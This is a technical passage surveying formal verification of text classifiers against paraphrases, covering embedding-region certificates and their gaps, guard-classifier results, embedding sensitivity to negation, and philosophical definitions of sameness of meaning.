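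A box can have a different width in each direction. Like the boxes around single-word embeddings, it runs from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate. But if the points lie along a diagonal, such as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the box is a square with an area of 4 that is almost entirely empty. A box rotated to follow the diagonal would have zero area, so Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes to match the directions in which the points vary most.

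The convex hull is tighter still. It consists of all weighted averages of the points and is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Computing it takes time that grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, or about 10⁵³ steps for 3,400 sentences with embeddings of 30 numbers. The time goes into listing the hull's flat faces, which can be extremely numerous. A hull around a handful of points has few faces, so hulls may be more practical for small regions than the formula suggests.

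### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region and the sentences it should represent, and it takes two forms. In the first, most points in a region correspond to no sentence. A proof can then fail because of a point that no text could produce, or succeed on a region that contains no sentence except the original.

The second is that a region can contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues consider a classifier that detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. One such question is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" They asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase it, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This is no longer a question about what the chatbot is. If both sentences lie in a verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to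 mislabel the second as a question about the chatbot's identity.

Researchers can find such errors only by embedding sentences and checking whether each one falls in the region. They cannot list the sentences in it, because the encoder does not map embeddings back to sentences.

### Small regions and large ones

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 questions, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 non-medical ones. They drew regions only around the questions about talking to a machine and the medical queries, because the remaining sentences don't share a meaning.

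They altered sentences at three levels. Character edits were typos, and word edits included deletions, repetitions, negation, and changes of order or tense. The language models Vicuna and Polyjuice rewrote whole sentences. Negating an identity question usually keeps its label, since "tell me if you are not a chatbot" still asks about identity. They did not negate medical queries, where negation would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

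The classifier had two layers and a clean accuracy of 93.6% on the robot questions and 94.5% on the medical data. The table shows two measures from the main experiments. Verifiability is the share of regions in which a program proves that every point gets the intended label. Generalisability is the share of a set of altered sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. The proofs were done with ERAN, a tool that computes bounds layer by layer. The boxes in the third row surround word edits for the robot questions and Polyjuice rewrites for the medical queries.

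| Regions | Robot: verifiability | Robot: generalisability | Medical: verifiability | Medical: generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

ERAN verified nearly all the small cubes, but for the medical queries these cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. The largest boxes contained many more, but ERAN could not verify any of those boxes.

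Boxes around altered versions did better than cubes of similar size. The word-edit boxes had about 1.3 times the volume of the larger cubes and contained more of the altered sentences. Marabou, a slower tool that can in principle decide every case, verified 11.69% of these boxes and 1.79% of the cubes. For the medical queries, it verified 61.57% of the Polyjuice boxes and 37.96% of the cubes. The Polyjuice boxes contained hardly more sentences than the cubes, despite having 200 times the volume, so their advantage is that they are easier to verify.

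Adversarial training, which searched each box for the points that the classifier handled worst, raised the share Marabou could verify to 45.12% for the word-edit boxes and 82.24% for the Polyjuice boxes. Clean accuracy fell by about one point on each dataset. Simply adding the Polyjuice rewrites to the training data lowered the share of verified Polyjuice boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%.

Verifiability also depends on the tool. For the same adversarially trained medical classifier and the same boxes, ERAN verified 57.36%, Marabou 82.24% and the newer αβ-CROWN 88.41%. A fourth tool, CORA, verified 29.10% with boxes and 55.73% with zonotopes, which fit the points more tightly.

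### How much generalisability shows

The 47.67% for robot questions is limited evidence about paraphrases. It includes sentences in all the word-edit boxes, although ERAN had verified only 1.80% of those boxes. The test sentences were also only typos and word edits of known questions, not rewritten sentences.

Casadio and colleagues later combined all three levels of alteration, using Vicuna for the rewrites, and counted only sentences inside verified regions. With their best classifiers, generalisability was 21.65% for the robot questions and 70.60% for the medical queries. Verifiability was almost the same, at 21.89% and 73.47%.

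This is probably because the test used the same altered sentences that had defined the boxes. The numbers of sentences match exactly, at 44,013 and 15,530. A box always contains the sentences it was drawn around, so verifying 70% of the boxes covers about 70% of those sentences. A better test would use paraphrases from another source, such as people who had not seen the generated ones.

### Sentences in the wrong region

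The third measure, embedding error, is the share of regions that contain at least one embedded sentence from the other class. It was at most 0.09% for the robot questions, or 3 of 3,400 regions, and zero for the medical queries. Only about 744 of the robot regions were verified in that experiment, so the 3 regions are about 0.4% of the verified ones.

Some of these errors may come from noisy labels. The robot dataset labels "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but shuffling the words of a genuine identity question can produce a very similar string that counts as positive.

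However, this measure cannot detect errors like the one in the Vicuna example. It detects altered versions of negative sentences that fall inside positive regions, but Vicuna's faulty rewrite started from a positive sentence and inherited its label. Two annotators checked 50 Vicuna rewrites from each dataset. For the robot questions, one judged the inherited label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. For the medical queries, the figures were 4% and 0%, though one annotator was unsure about another 26%.

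Vicuna produced about four rewrites per robot question. If a fifth of them have the wrong label, and the errors are independent, more than half of the boxes contain at least one mislabeled rewrite. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and the annotators often disagreed about which labels were wrong. But it is so far above the published embedding error of 0.09% that this error cannot be taken as the total share of flawed regions.

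Casadio and colleagues also tried discarding every altered sentence whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. This removed a third of the Vicuna rewrites of robot questions and slightly raised verifiability. But the filter keeps any altered sentence that the encoder wrongly places near the original.

### The proved link and the measured ones

A region S gives a guarantee about all paraphrases of x only if three statements hold:

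1. Every paraphrase of x has its embedding in S.
2. N gives every point in S the same label.
3. That label is correct for every sentence whose embedding is in S.

The proof establishes only that the classifier gives the same label throughout the region. If all paraphrases of a sentence also fall inside the region, they all receive that label, and if the label is correct for every sentence in the region, it is correct for all the paraphrases. Generalisability tests the first of these conditions, and embedding error tests the second. Both are measured on samples of sentences, so neither can rule out an exception.

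Synonym certificates do not have this weakness in the first statement, because their boxes are built to contain every allowed word. But nobody can list all the paraphrases of a sentence to build a region the same way.

Without the first statement, the proof is of little use once the classifier is running. To check whether a new question lies in a verified region, the operator has to compute its embedding, which N can then label directly. Casadio and colleagues suggest a chatbot filter that combines the classifier with the verified regions, but checking the regions cannot catch a question that N misses, because N already labels every point in a verified positive region as positive.

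Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply the same idea to larger models, but their proofs cover even less of the classifier. They trained guard classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect toxic text. Their regions are rotated boxes around the vectors that the models compute for 10,000 toxic texts just before the final step. That step is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so the interval rule for affine layers gives the exact lowest score in a box almost instantly.

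For all three models, in every configuration, this calculation found a point in the boxes that the classifier would label harmless. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but they cannot turn them back into text, so nobody knows whether any text produces them. Each lowest-scoring point is a corner of a box and combines extreme values that may never occur together.

With such a simple final step, the convex hull would be easy to check because, as with the simplex used for typos, only the corners matter. Every corner is the vector of a known toxic text, so verifying the hull would be the same as an ordinary test of the classifier on the 10,000 texts.

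The boxes also missed many new texts. A single box for the Llama classifier contained the vectors of only 23% of toxic texts held back for testing, and splitting it into several boxes raised that share to at most 28%.

### Whether better embeddings would close the gap

Encoders keep improving, so the errors might eventually disappear. For that to happen, an encoder would have to place every paraphrase of x closer than any sentence with a different meaning. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* expresses this requirement as a gap:

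Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv².

R_inv is the distance from x to the farthest text on a list of edits that keep the meaning, and R_sig is the distance from x to the nearest text on a list of edits that change it. A ball around x can contain every text on the first list and none on the second exactly when the gap, R_sig − R_inv, is positive.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models on this kind of comparison. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and generates a new sentence from it. Swapping the roles in "The snake bites the tiger" gives "The tiger bites the snake". They checked whether the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was.

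| Change | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 30.96% |
| Negation | 29.17% |
| Swapped roles | 20.84% |
| Removing a detail | 10.33% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.69% |

In each of these cases, any ball around the original that contains the paraphrase also contains the altered sentence. The best model scored 0.95 out of 1 on paraphrases that reuse most of the original's words, but 0.80 on more varied ones. Most of the models tested in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed to place a paraphrase closer to the original than a negated sentence in a simple example. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that some models separate negated sentences well from lightly altered ones, while others place the negated sentences closer to the original.

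These results do not mean that embeddings ignore negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that negating a sentence keeps most of its words, while restating it replaces most of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversed decisions and 0.06 for full restatements. In a plain comparison, reversing a decision moved the embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. In a design that separated the effects of meaning and word overlap, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

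The embeddings therefore respond to both meaning and wording. The plain comparison is still the relevant one for certificates, because a useful region has to include paraphrases that share few words with the original and exclude negations that share most of its words.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, compared English sentences and altered versions of them with translations of the originals in more than 275 languages. Because the translations are in another language, an altered version gains less from sharing words with the original. Negation was now the easiest change to detect, while swapped roles and opposites were harder. No model was perfect, and accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed.

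Qwen3-Embedding improved with size, scoring 0.691 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.801 with 8 billion (guessing scores 0.5). LaBSE, a much smaller model trained to match translations, scored 0.879. How a model is trained therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size, and further improvement is likely.

Better encoders would make exceptions to the first and third statements rarer, but a higher test score would not prove that there are none. The right distance between two texts also depends on the task. A question about whether a chatbot is human and its negated version usually belong in the same region, while a film review and its negated version may not. An encoder that always got the distances right for one task would have solved that classification task, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for distances in general.

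## Whether sameness of meaning can be defined formally

An exact definition of "y means the same as x" would remove the need for distances and samples. The perturbation set N(x) could consist of all the texts that satisfy the definition, and a certificate would then cover every paraphrase of x. Let L(x) be the correct label of x, and let x ~ y stand for "x and y have the same meaning". A certificate needs a relation that meets three conditions:

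1. If x ~ y, then L(x) = L(y).
2. For each x, a computer can enclose all the texts y with x ~ y in a set that a proof method can handle, without letting in texts with a different correct label.
3. The relation holds between ordinary paraphrases.

Without the third condition, the task is trivial. A definition could treat each text as having the same meaning only as itself. N(x) would then contain only x, so the label could not change, but the certificate would cover no paraphrases.

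### Chains of near-synonyms

Sameness of meaning is transitive, so if x means the same as y, and y the same as z, then x means the same as z. Every text also means the same as itself, and the order of the two texts being compared doesn't matter. These three properties make sameness an equivalence relation, which sorts all texts into separate classes. Similarity is not transitive, because small differences add up.

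Equality of labels is transitive, so if every step in a chain of texts keeps the correct label, the first and last texts share that label. If a chain of similar texts leads from praise to criticism, then at least one step either changes the correct label or produces a text that has none.

The word lists of Jia and colleagues contain such chains. Grouping all words linked by a chain puts "good" and "bad" in the same class, which contains 19,122 of the 50,000 words. Another 24,389 words have no neighbours, which leaves only 6,489 (13%) in classes of intermediate size. Treated as an equivalence relation, the neighbour lists therefore make most words either unique or interchangeable with thousands of others.

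Some chains are due to ambiguity. *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) gives the example of "accusation", "charge" and "cost". The first two can mean the same thing, and so can the last two, but an accusation is not a cost. Linking senses instead of words would break this chain, but a program would then have to identify the sense of each word in a text.

Other chains come from gradual differences in meaning, and separating the senses of each word doesn't remove them. In the series "superb", "excellent", "good", "decent", "passable", "mediocre", "poor", neighbours are close in meaning, but the first and last are opposites. Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, consider similar series of whole sentences, in which each sentence plays the same role in a person's thinking as the next, although the first and last play different roles.

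One option is to accept that sameness of meaning is not transitive. Berto and Hornischer construct a formal theory that allows this, but they also cite Hannes Leitgeb's result that an intransitive account cannot satisfy even a minimal form of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts. Synonym certificates rely on something like this principle, because they list replacements for each word separately and assume that the whole altered text keeps its label.

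Swapping similar words therefore sometimes changes the correct label, while treating similarity as an equivalence puts "good" and "bad" in the same class. A designer can avoid both problems by dividing the words into small classes, for example with a border between "passable" and "mediocre". Some near-synonyms then fall into different classes, so certificates do not cover swaps between them. The designer also has to know where the correct label changes to put the borders in the right places.

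*The Arabic Ontology* (2022) defines two terms as synonyms if and only if they express the same concept, which makes synonymy transitive by definition. But someone still has to decide whether "decent" and "passable" express one concept or two.

### Same truth conditions

A common definition in logic and linguistics is that two sentences have the same meaning if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. This definition correctly treats "The critics loved the film" and "The film was loved by the critics" as having the same meaning, and it separates both from their negations. It is also transitive. Closeness of embeddings, by contrast, is a matter of degree, and a sentence's embedding can be closer to that of its negation than to that of a paraphrase.

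The definition fails for sentences that cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hyperintensionality* (2021) compares "2+2 = 4" with "Equilateral triangles are equiangular". Both are true in every possible situation, so by this definition they have the same meaning. A classifier that sorts sentences into arithmetic and geometry should give them different labels, which violates the first condition.

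Ordinary statements of fact are also a problem for the definition. A 40% chance of success is the same as a 60% chance of failure, but according to the entry, people are more likely to expect a good outcome when they read the first description. If a classifier has to predict whether a message will encourage its readers, the correct label can differ between the two. The definition also doesn't cover questions and requests, which are not true or false, so a chatbot filter would need a separate definition for those.

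According to *Saying the Same Thing* (2026), Timothy Williamson has argued that sentences true in the same situations express the same content, and that apparent counterexamples come from unreliable mental shortcuts. The paper replies that it is easy to produce more of these counterexamples. The dispute matters less for classifiers than for philosophy. If a label depends on readers' reactions, and readers react differently to two sentences, the labels differ whether or not the sentences have the same content.

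A natural repair is to require the same subject matter as well as the same truth conditions. This distinguishes arithmetic statements from geometric ones. Berto and Hornischer illustrate why subject matter counts with William III of England, who could believe that his country would avoid war with France. He could not believe that either England would avoid war with France or France would develop nuclear weapons, because he had no idea of nuclear weapons. The longer claim follows logically from the shorter one but introduces a new subject.

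How finely a definition should distinguish meanings is still unsettled. A definition that is too coarse treats texts with different labels as having the same meaning, while one as fine as the wording itself rules out every paraphrase. Berto and Hornischer argue that the order of the parts joined by "and" should normally not matter, so "Lucy is a lawyer and an expert chess player" means the same with its halves swapped. But "Lucy got sick and went to the hospital" suggests a different order of events from "Lucy went to the hospital and got sick", and a classifier that looks for complaints about medical care should label those two differently.

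### Mutual entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences that entail each other are true in the same situations, so in this strict sense mutual entailment is equivalent to the previous definition. Mutual entailment is easier to apply, though, because people and language models can judge it one pair at a time, using the looser everyday standard of what a reader would infer.

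Semantic entropy, a measure of a language model's uncertainty, relies on judgements of whether answers mean the same thing. The procedure samples several answers to the same question and groups those that a model judges to entail each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The more evenly the answers are spread over different groups, the higher the entropy. One wrong judgement changes the entropy only a little, so mutual entailment is a suitable definition of sameness for measuring uncertainty.

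A certificate tolerates much less error, since a single wrongly included text can make it guarantee a wrong label. The language model that Pinneri and Louizos used to judge paraphrases accepted many that people rated as less than equivalent. A model's judgements also may not be transitive. The usual procedure for semantic entropy compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

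A relation defined by a model's judgements is formal, because running the model on any pair of texts determines whether they count as equivalent. But a certificate would have to cover every text that the model accepts as equivalent to x. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, too many to check individually, so the proof would need bounds on the judging model as well as on the classifier. A successful proof would guarantee that the classifier gives the same label to every text the model accepts as equivalent to x, including any accepted by mistake.

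Everyday inference also depends on what the reader knows. Berto and Hornischer point out that someone who learns that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, but will drop that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. They define two sentences as cognitively synonymous for a person if, given that person's knowledge and concepts, each can be inferred from the other in this way. "Groundhogs are rodents" and "Woodchucks are rodents" are synonymous for most zoologists, who know that the two names refer to the same animal. In messages about drug sales, "snow" and "cocaine" may be synonyms for the people exchanging them but not for the people who labelled a filter's training data, so the filter's designer has to decide whose knowledge determines which words are synonyms.

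### Interchangeability in every context

One can ask whether two expressions are interchangeable, rather than comparing whole sentences. Under WordNet's definition, two expressions are synonyms in a given context if exchanging them there doesn't change whether the statement is true. *The Arabic Ontology* objects that this definition is too broad. If "The woman I met yesterday was very smart" is true, it stays true when "person" replaces "woman", but the two words are not synonyms.

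A much stricter definition requires synonyms to be interchangeable in every context. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, tested this proposal on "bachelor" and "unmarried man". The pair fails because "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" is true but becomes false when "unmarried man" is substituted. "Bachelor of arts" causes a similar problem. Quine was willing to set these cases aside by treating quotations and fixed phrases as single words.

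The result then depends on which other words the language contains. Suppose every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language that only describes which things have which properties, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are interchangeable everywhere, although their meanings differ. If the language also contains the word "necessarily", they are no longer interchangeable, because it is necessary that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has a kidney.

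However, Quine argued that this use of "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already knows which statements are true because of their meaning. To know that, one must already know which words are synonyms. He called the argument "not flatly circular, but something like it".

Statements about belief make interchangeability even harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* supplement describes a puzzle that Benson Mates published in 1950. The sentence "Nobody doubts that whoever thinks lawyers are rich thinks lawyers are rich" is true. Replacing the last "lawyers" with "attorneys" makes it false if even one philosopher doubts that the two beliefs always go together, and some philosophers do. Since such a doubt is possible for almost any pair of synonyms, hardly any pair would pass the test.

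Alonzo Church replied in 1954 with an argument from translation. German has no single word for "fortnight", so it translates "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" identically. A sentence that says someone doubts one but not the other therefore becomes a contradiction in German. Church concluded that the doubt must be about the English words. Tyler Burge objected that a doubt about the words leads to a doubt about the things, since something fits the description "is an attorney" exactly when it is an attorney. The supplement rejects this objection because the step requires knowing what "attorney" means, which the doubter may not know.

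Papers still disagree about where synonyms can be exchanged. *Lexical predicates do substitute in fine-grained attitudes* defends exchanging them anywhere outside quotations, while *The Combinatorics of Salva Veritate Principles* (2022) considers it plausible that natural languages need a weaker rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains how Goodman reached the most extreme conclusion in 1949, that no two expressions are synonymous and likeness of meaning is a matter of degree. If terms that apply to the same things were synonyms, "unicorn" and "centaur" would be synonyms, because both apply to nothing. But a picture of a unicorn is not a picture of a centaur, so Goodman also compared what the compounds containing each term apply to. This distinguishes even "bachelor" from "unmarried man", because the phrase "a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a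 description of a bachelor and not a description of an unmarried man. A similar phrase can be built for any two terms.

Under Goodman's standard, every set N(x) contains only x. A looser standard could ignore contexts that do not matter for the task, such as belief reports and letter counts, which are rare in film reviews. Two words would then be interchangeable for a task if exchanging them never changes the correct label of any text. This relation is transitive, and it covers several swaps at once because each swap leaves the label unchanged.

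In a certified synonym list, replacing a word with its listed synonym must never change a text's correct label. Checking this condition requires the correct label of every text that contains either word. Even close synonyms may fail it. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are usually interchangeable in a hotel review, but "the effects look cheap" is a clear criticism and "the effects look inexpensive" is not.

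### Same pattern of use

Perhaps two expressions have the same meaning if they occur equally often in the same contexts, which we can count without knowing the correct labels. Word vectors apply this idea roughly, which is why "good" and "bad" are close together. A richer record of use might separate them, since people tend to write true things, and true statements carry information about meaning.

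*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what can in principle be learned from such evidence. It considers a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a true answer. These questions are modeled on assertions, which are lines in a program that check whether two quantities are equal.

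If every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, the learner can succeed. It queries all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one equal in value to the target. For the target "2+6", this is "8". The target "4+4" leads to the same string, so the learner identifies the two as equivalent. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the target itself.

The result changes when an expression can have different values in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that test whether a number n is smaller than a fixed but unknown number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to find out whether the test "n < M" always gives the same result as "true". If it tries values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "same", M could be infinite, in which case the two are always equivalent, or it could be 1,001, in which case they differ from n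 = 1,001 onwards. However many values the learner tries, a larger one might give a different answer, so no finite number of questions is enough.

Natural languages contain many expressions whose value depends on context, such as "it" and "that". Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version of their example but prove nothing about English as a whole. They expect natural language to be harder than code, if anything.

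The theorem is limited in two ways. It requires the learner to be right in every context, so it does not rule out a learner that is almost always right. It also sets no maximum size for the contexts. If n cannot exceed a million, the learner can find where the answer changes by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions.

The first of these limits is little help for certificates, which require proof and not just a relation that is almost always right. A relation estimated from use is a hypothesis about contexts that nobody has observed, and any errors in it would carry over to every perturbation set built from it.

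### Approximate paraphrase

Linguists usually mean something looser by "paraphrase". In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) define quasi-paraphrases as sentences or phrases that express approximately the same meaning in different words. They deliberately ignore differences in attitude, so they count "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" as paraphrases, although a sentiment classifier should probably distinguish between them.

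Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases. To test the list, they made ten sentence pairs for each kind and asked two annotators whether each pair was a paraphrase. The table gives examples of some of the kinds, and the percentages are for the test pairs.

| Kind of change | Example | Judged a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Google bought YouTube → Google acquired YouTube | 95% |
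| Approximate number | at least 23 soldiers → about 25 soldiers | 95% |
| Active to passive | Pat loves Chris → Chris is loved by Pat | 85% |
| Possible outcome | Google is in talks to buy YouTube → Google bought YouTube | 70% |
| Tense | Pat loved Chris → Pat loves Chris | 70% |
| Device to operator | the plane took off → the pilot took off | 30% |

Each percentage is based on 20 judgements, so 95% and 85% differ by only two. Still, the annotators accepted most changes of tense and most replacements of an action with its possible outcome, although both can make a true sentence false. For example, a classifier that detects completed takeovers should label "in talks to buy" and "bought" differently.

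Small changes of number also form chains. If "23" may become "25", repeated steps of the same size can turn 23 soldiers into 2,300.

Some quasi-paraphrases depend on facts outside the text. "We must work hard to win this election" can become "The Democrats must work hard to win this election", but only if a Democrat is speaking. Bhagat and Hovy attributed 32% of the changes in a sample from one paraphrase collection to outside knowledge, and 6% in a sample from another. They concluded that whether a paraphrase is useful probably depends on the application. The broad notion of quasi-paraphrase includes the rewordings people actually produce, so it meets the third condition well, but it often fails the first.

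### Texts that describe programs

Even a perfect definition of sameness of meaning might be impossible for a computer to apply. Texts can state facts of arithmetic and describe computer programs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever.

This makes sameness of truth conditions undecidable. For any program P, consider these two texts:

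- The following program eventually stops: (the full code of P)
- Two plus two is four

The second text is true in every possible situation. Whether P stops is a mathematical fact, so the first text is either true in every situation or false in every situation. The two texts therefore have the same truth conditions exactly when P stops. An algorithm that could compare the truth conditions of any two texts could also decide whether any given program stops, and no algorithm can do that. Strict mutual entailment is undecidable for the same reason.

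The argument does not apply to every definition of meaning. If meaning includes subject matter, the two texts differ in meaning whether or not P stops, because only one is about a program. A definition based closely on sentence structure can be decidable, but it covers fewer paraphrases.

For some tasks, the correct label is undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine from source code, for every program, whether running it would ever delete a file. A classifier for that task must give a wrong answer or no answer on some inputs, however its designers define sameness of meaning.

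Undecidability is a weaker obstacle in practice because it rules out only a single algorithm for texts of unlimited length. A classifier that reads at most 512 tokens has finitely many possible inputs, so a complete table of equivalent pairs exists, and looking up a pair would decide whether its texts are equivalent. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁶ texts of that length, and the table's existence does not provide a way to compile it.

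Many texts belong to simpler fragments of language. One such fragment consists of sentences that combine basic claims using only "and", "or" and "not". "It was neither funny nor exciting" and "It was not funny and it was not exciting" are equivalent because they agree for every combination of true and false basic claims. With 20 basic claims, a program can check all 1,048,576 combinations in very little time.

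Researchers have also studied how much computation richer fragments of natural language require. The weak point is translating ordinary text into these fragments. A literal translation of "the film is not bad" is only the negation of "the film is bad", but readers usually take the sentence as mild praise.

Certification is also possible without a procedure that decides every case. One kind of test accepts a text only when it can prove that the meaning is the same, and otherwise gives no result. The accepted texts are all paraphrases, so a certificate over them is reliable, but it leaves some paraphrases out. Another kind of test rejects a text only when it can prove that the meaning differs. A certificate over the texts it does not reject covers every paraphrase, along with some texts that mean something else. If any of these extra texts has a different correct label, the certificate guarantees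 that the classifier mislabels at least one text.

### Same label, and the charge of circularity

The simplest way to meet the first condition is to define two texts as equivalent if they have the same correct label. This relation is transitive, and it holds between all paraphrases that should keep the same label. It is a poor definition of meaning, since praise for a thriller and praise for a musical would count as equivalent, but a certificate requires no finer distinction than the label.

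But the perturbation set of a positive review would then be the set of all positive reviews. A computer that could describe this set would already have solved the classification task, so nobody would need to certify a second classifier.

A similar argument applies to any relation in which related texts have the same correct label. Suppose sameness of meaning is such a relation. If a classifier gives the same label to all texts with a given meaning, and that label is correct for one of them, it is correct for all of them. Proving that the classifier is robust to every change that preserves meaning, and right about at least one text for each meaning, would therefore prove that it never makes a mistake.

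Stating the claim also requires a judge that can tell whether any two texts have the same meaning. Like Tramèr and colleagues' perfect distance, such a judge could classify every text if given one labelled example from each class. The definition therefore seems to require the classifier that the designer set out to build.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition of semantic robustness explicitly includes a judge. It assumes an oracle that is always right about a task and rejects texts that don't belong to it, such as a risotto recipe among film reviews. The definition allows a linguistic rule, such as one that negates a sentence, to generate only texts that the oracle accepts. They note that in practice people serve as the oracle.

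Semantic robustness is also a weaker requirement than certified robustness. A classifier is semantically robust to a rule if its average performance on the generated texts is at most a small amount below its usual performance. This definition allows some errors and allows the correct label to change when the rule reverses the meaning. People can check a sample of texts for such a test, but not every member of a perturbation set.

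The objection that a definition of sameness is circular is stronger when the definition sorts texts into fewer groups. Imagine a task with two labels and 1,000 possible opinions, each of which can be worded in 1,000 ways. A procedure that can tell whether two texts have the same label needs only two labelled examples, one for each label, to classify all million texts, so it already does the classifier's job. A procedure that can tell whether two texts have the same meaning needs 1,000 labelled examples, one for each opinion, because it can recognise two wordings of an opinion without knowing whether that opinion is positive or negative. Real texts can express an enormous number of opinions, so such a procedure would be far from a classifier.

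A reader can recognise some changes as harmless without understanding the text. Anyone who knows English grammar can see that "The flumps zorked the film" and "The film was zorked by the flumps" report the same event, even without knowing whether zorking is praise. Likewise, one can replace "a fortnight" with "fourteen days" without knowing whether a review is favourable. A perturbation set can therefore be built from such changes without presupposing the classifier's answer.

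Even these rules have exceptions. "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" lets each person speak a different pair, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone in the room" suggests one shared pair. A rule that turns active sentences into passive ones would have to exclude such cases. The rule also changes the correct label if the task is to find passive sentences. The designer therefore has to assume that the correct labels for the task don't depend on whether a sentence is active or passive. People can examine this single assumption without labelling every text.

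Dictionaries alone cannot justify these assumptions. Quine pointed out that a dictionary defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because people already use the words that way, so the entry records a synonymy that already exists. He recognised one clear exception, in which someone introduces a new abbreviation and stipulates what it stands for.

Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, falls between reporting how a word is used and stipulating a new meaning. It keeps the word's established use where that use is clear and makes it more precise elsewhere. Quine noted that two explications can serve the same purpose equally well and still disagree outside the clear cases. Two designers could therefore have good reason to define "same meaning" differently for the same classifier, and a text could have a valid certificate under one definition and none under the other.

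## What can be guaranteed with a partial definition of meaning

A designer who cannot fully define sameness of meaning can still define part of it. The designer can write rules that generate acceptable rewordings, list the rewordings one by one, draw them from a language model, or use a model to identify which texts have kept their meaning. Each method gives a computer something definite to check but relies on an assumption that only people can check.

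### Rules for altering strings

Interval methods can certify some of the rules written in the transformation language of *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. A specification in this language has the form

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)},

where transformation Tᵢ may apply up to δᵢ times. Each transformation pairs a pattern φ for finding pieces of text with a function f that returns their possible replacements. For example, one transformation might replace "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another might swap two adjacent vowels. If each may apply once, "This house is nice" has six versions, because "house" may become "huose" and the last word has three options.

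The function f is unrestricted, so in principle the language can express any rewording. A designer could match a whole sentence and have f return a list of paraphrases. In practice, φ is a regular expression, which matches patterns of characters without regard to grammar. For example, a rule that turns "The A loved the B" into "The B was loved by the A" works for "The critics who saw it early loved the film", but it turns "The critics said the audience loved the film" into "The film was loved by the critics said the audience". A function that analysed the grammar first could avoid this mistake, but the quality of the rewordings would then depend on the analysis.

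Altered pieces also cannot overlap. Once a rule has rewritten a whole sentence, no other rule can add a typo or a synonym to it. Those changes are possible only if the first rule's function includes them.

A certificate over a specification proves that the classifier gives the same label to every string the rules generate. The designer has to assume that all these strings have the same correct label. One of the paper's examples deletes common words, so that "They are at school" can become "They are school". Some standard lists of common words include "not", and with such a list, the rule turns "The ending is not good" into "The ending is good". A person can spot this problem by reading the rule and its word list, but such problems are much harder to spot when the specification is a threshold on embedding distance.

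### Robustness to a rule within a tolerance

Semantic robustness, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's notion from the previous section, also covers rules that change the correct label. A linguistic rule turns a text into a set of texts, none of which their oracle rejects. In their example, shallow negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and other negative verdicts. The rule excludes double negatives such as "it is false that the movie wasn't good".

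Let p be the classifier's accuracy on an ordinary test set and p′ its accuracy on the generated texts. The classifier is robust to R at s, within a tolerance τ, if

E[p′] ≥ p − τ,

where E stands for the average over S′.

Unlike a certificate, this condition requires the right label, so a classifier that calls every text positive fails the negation test completely.

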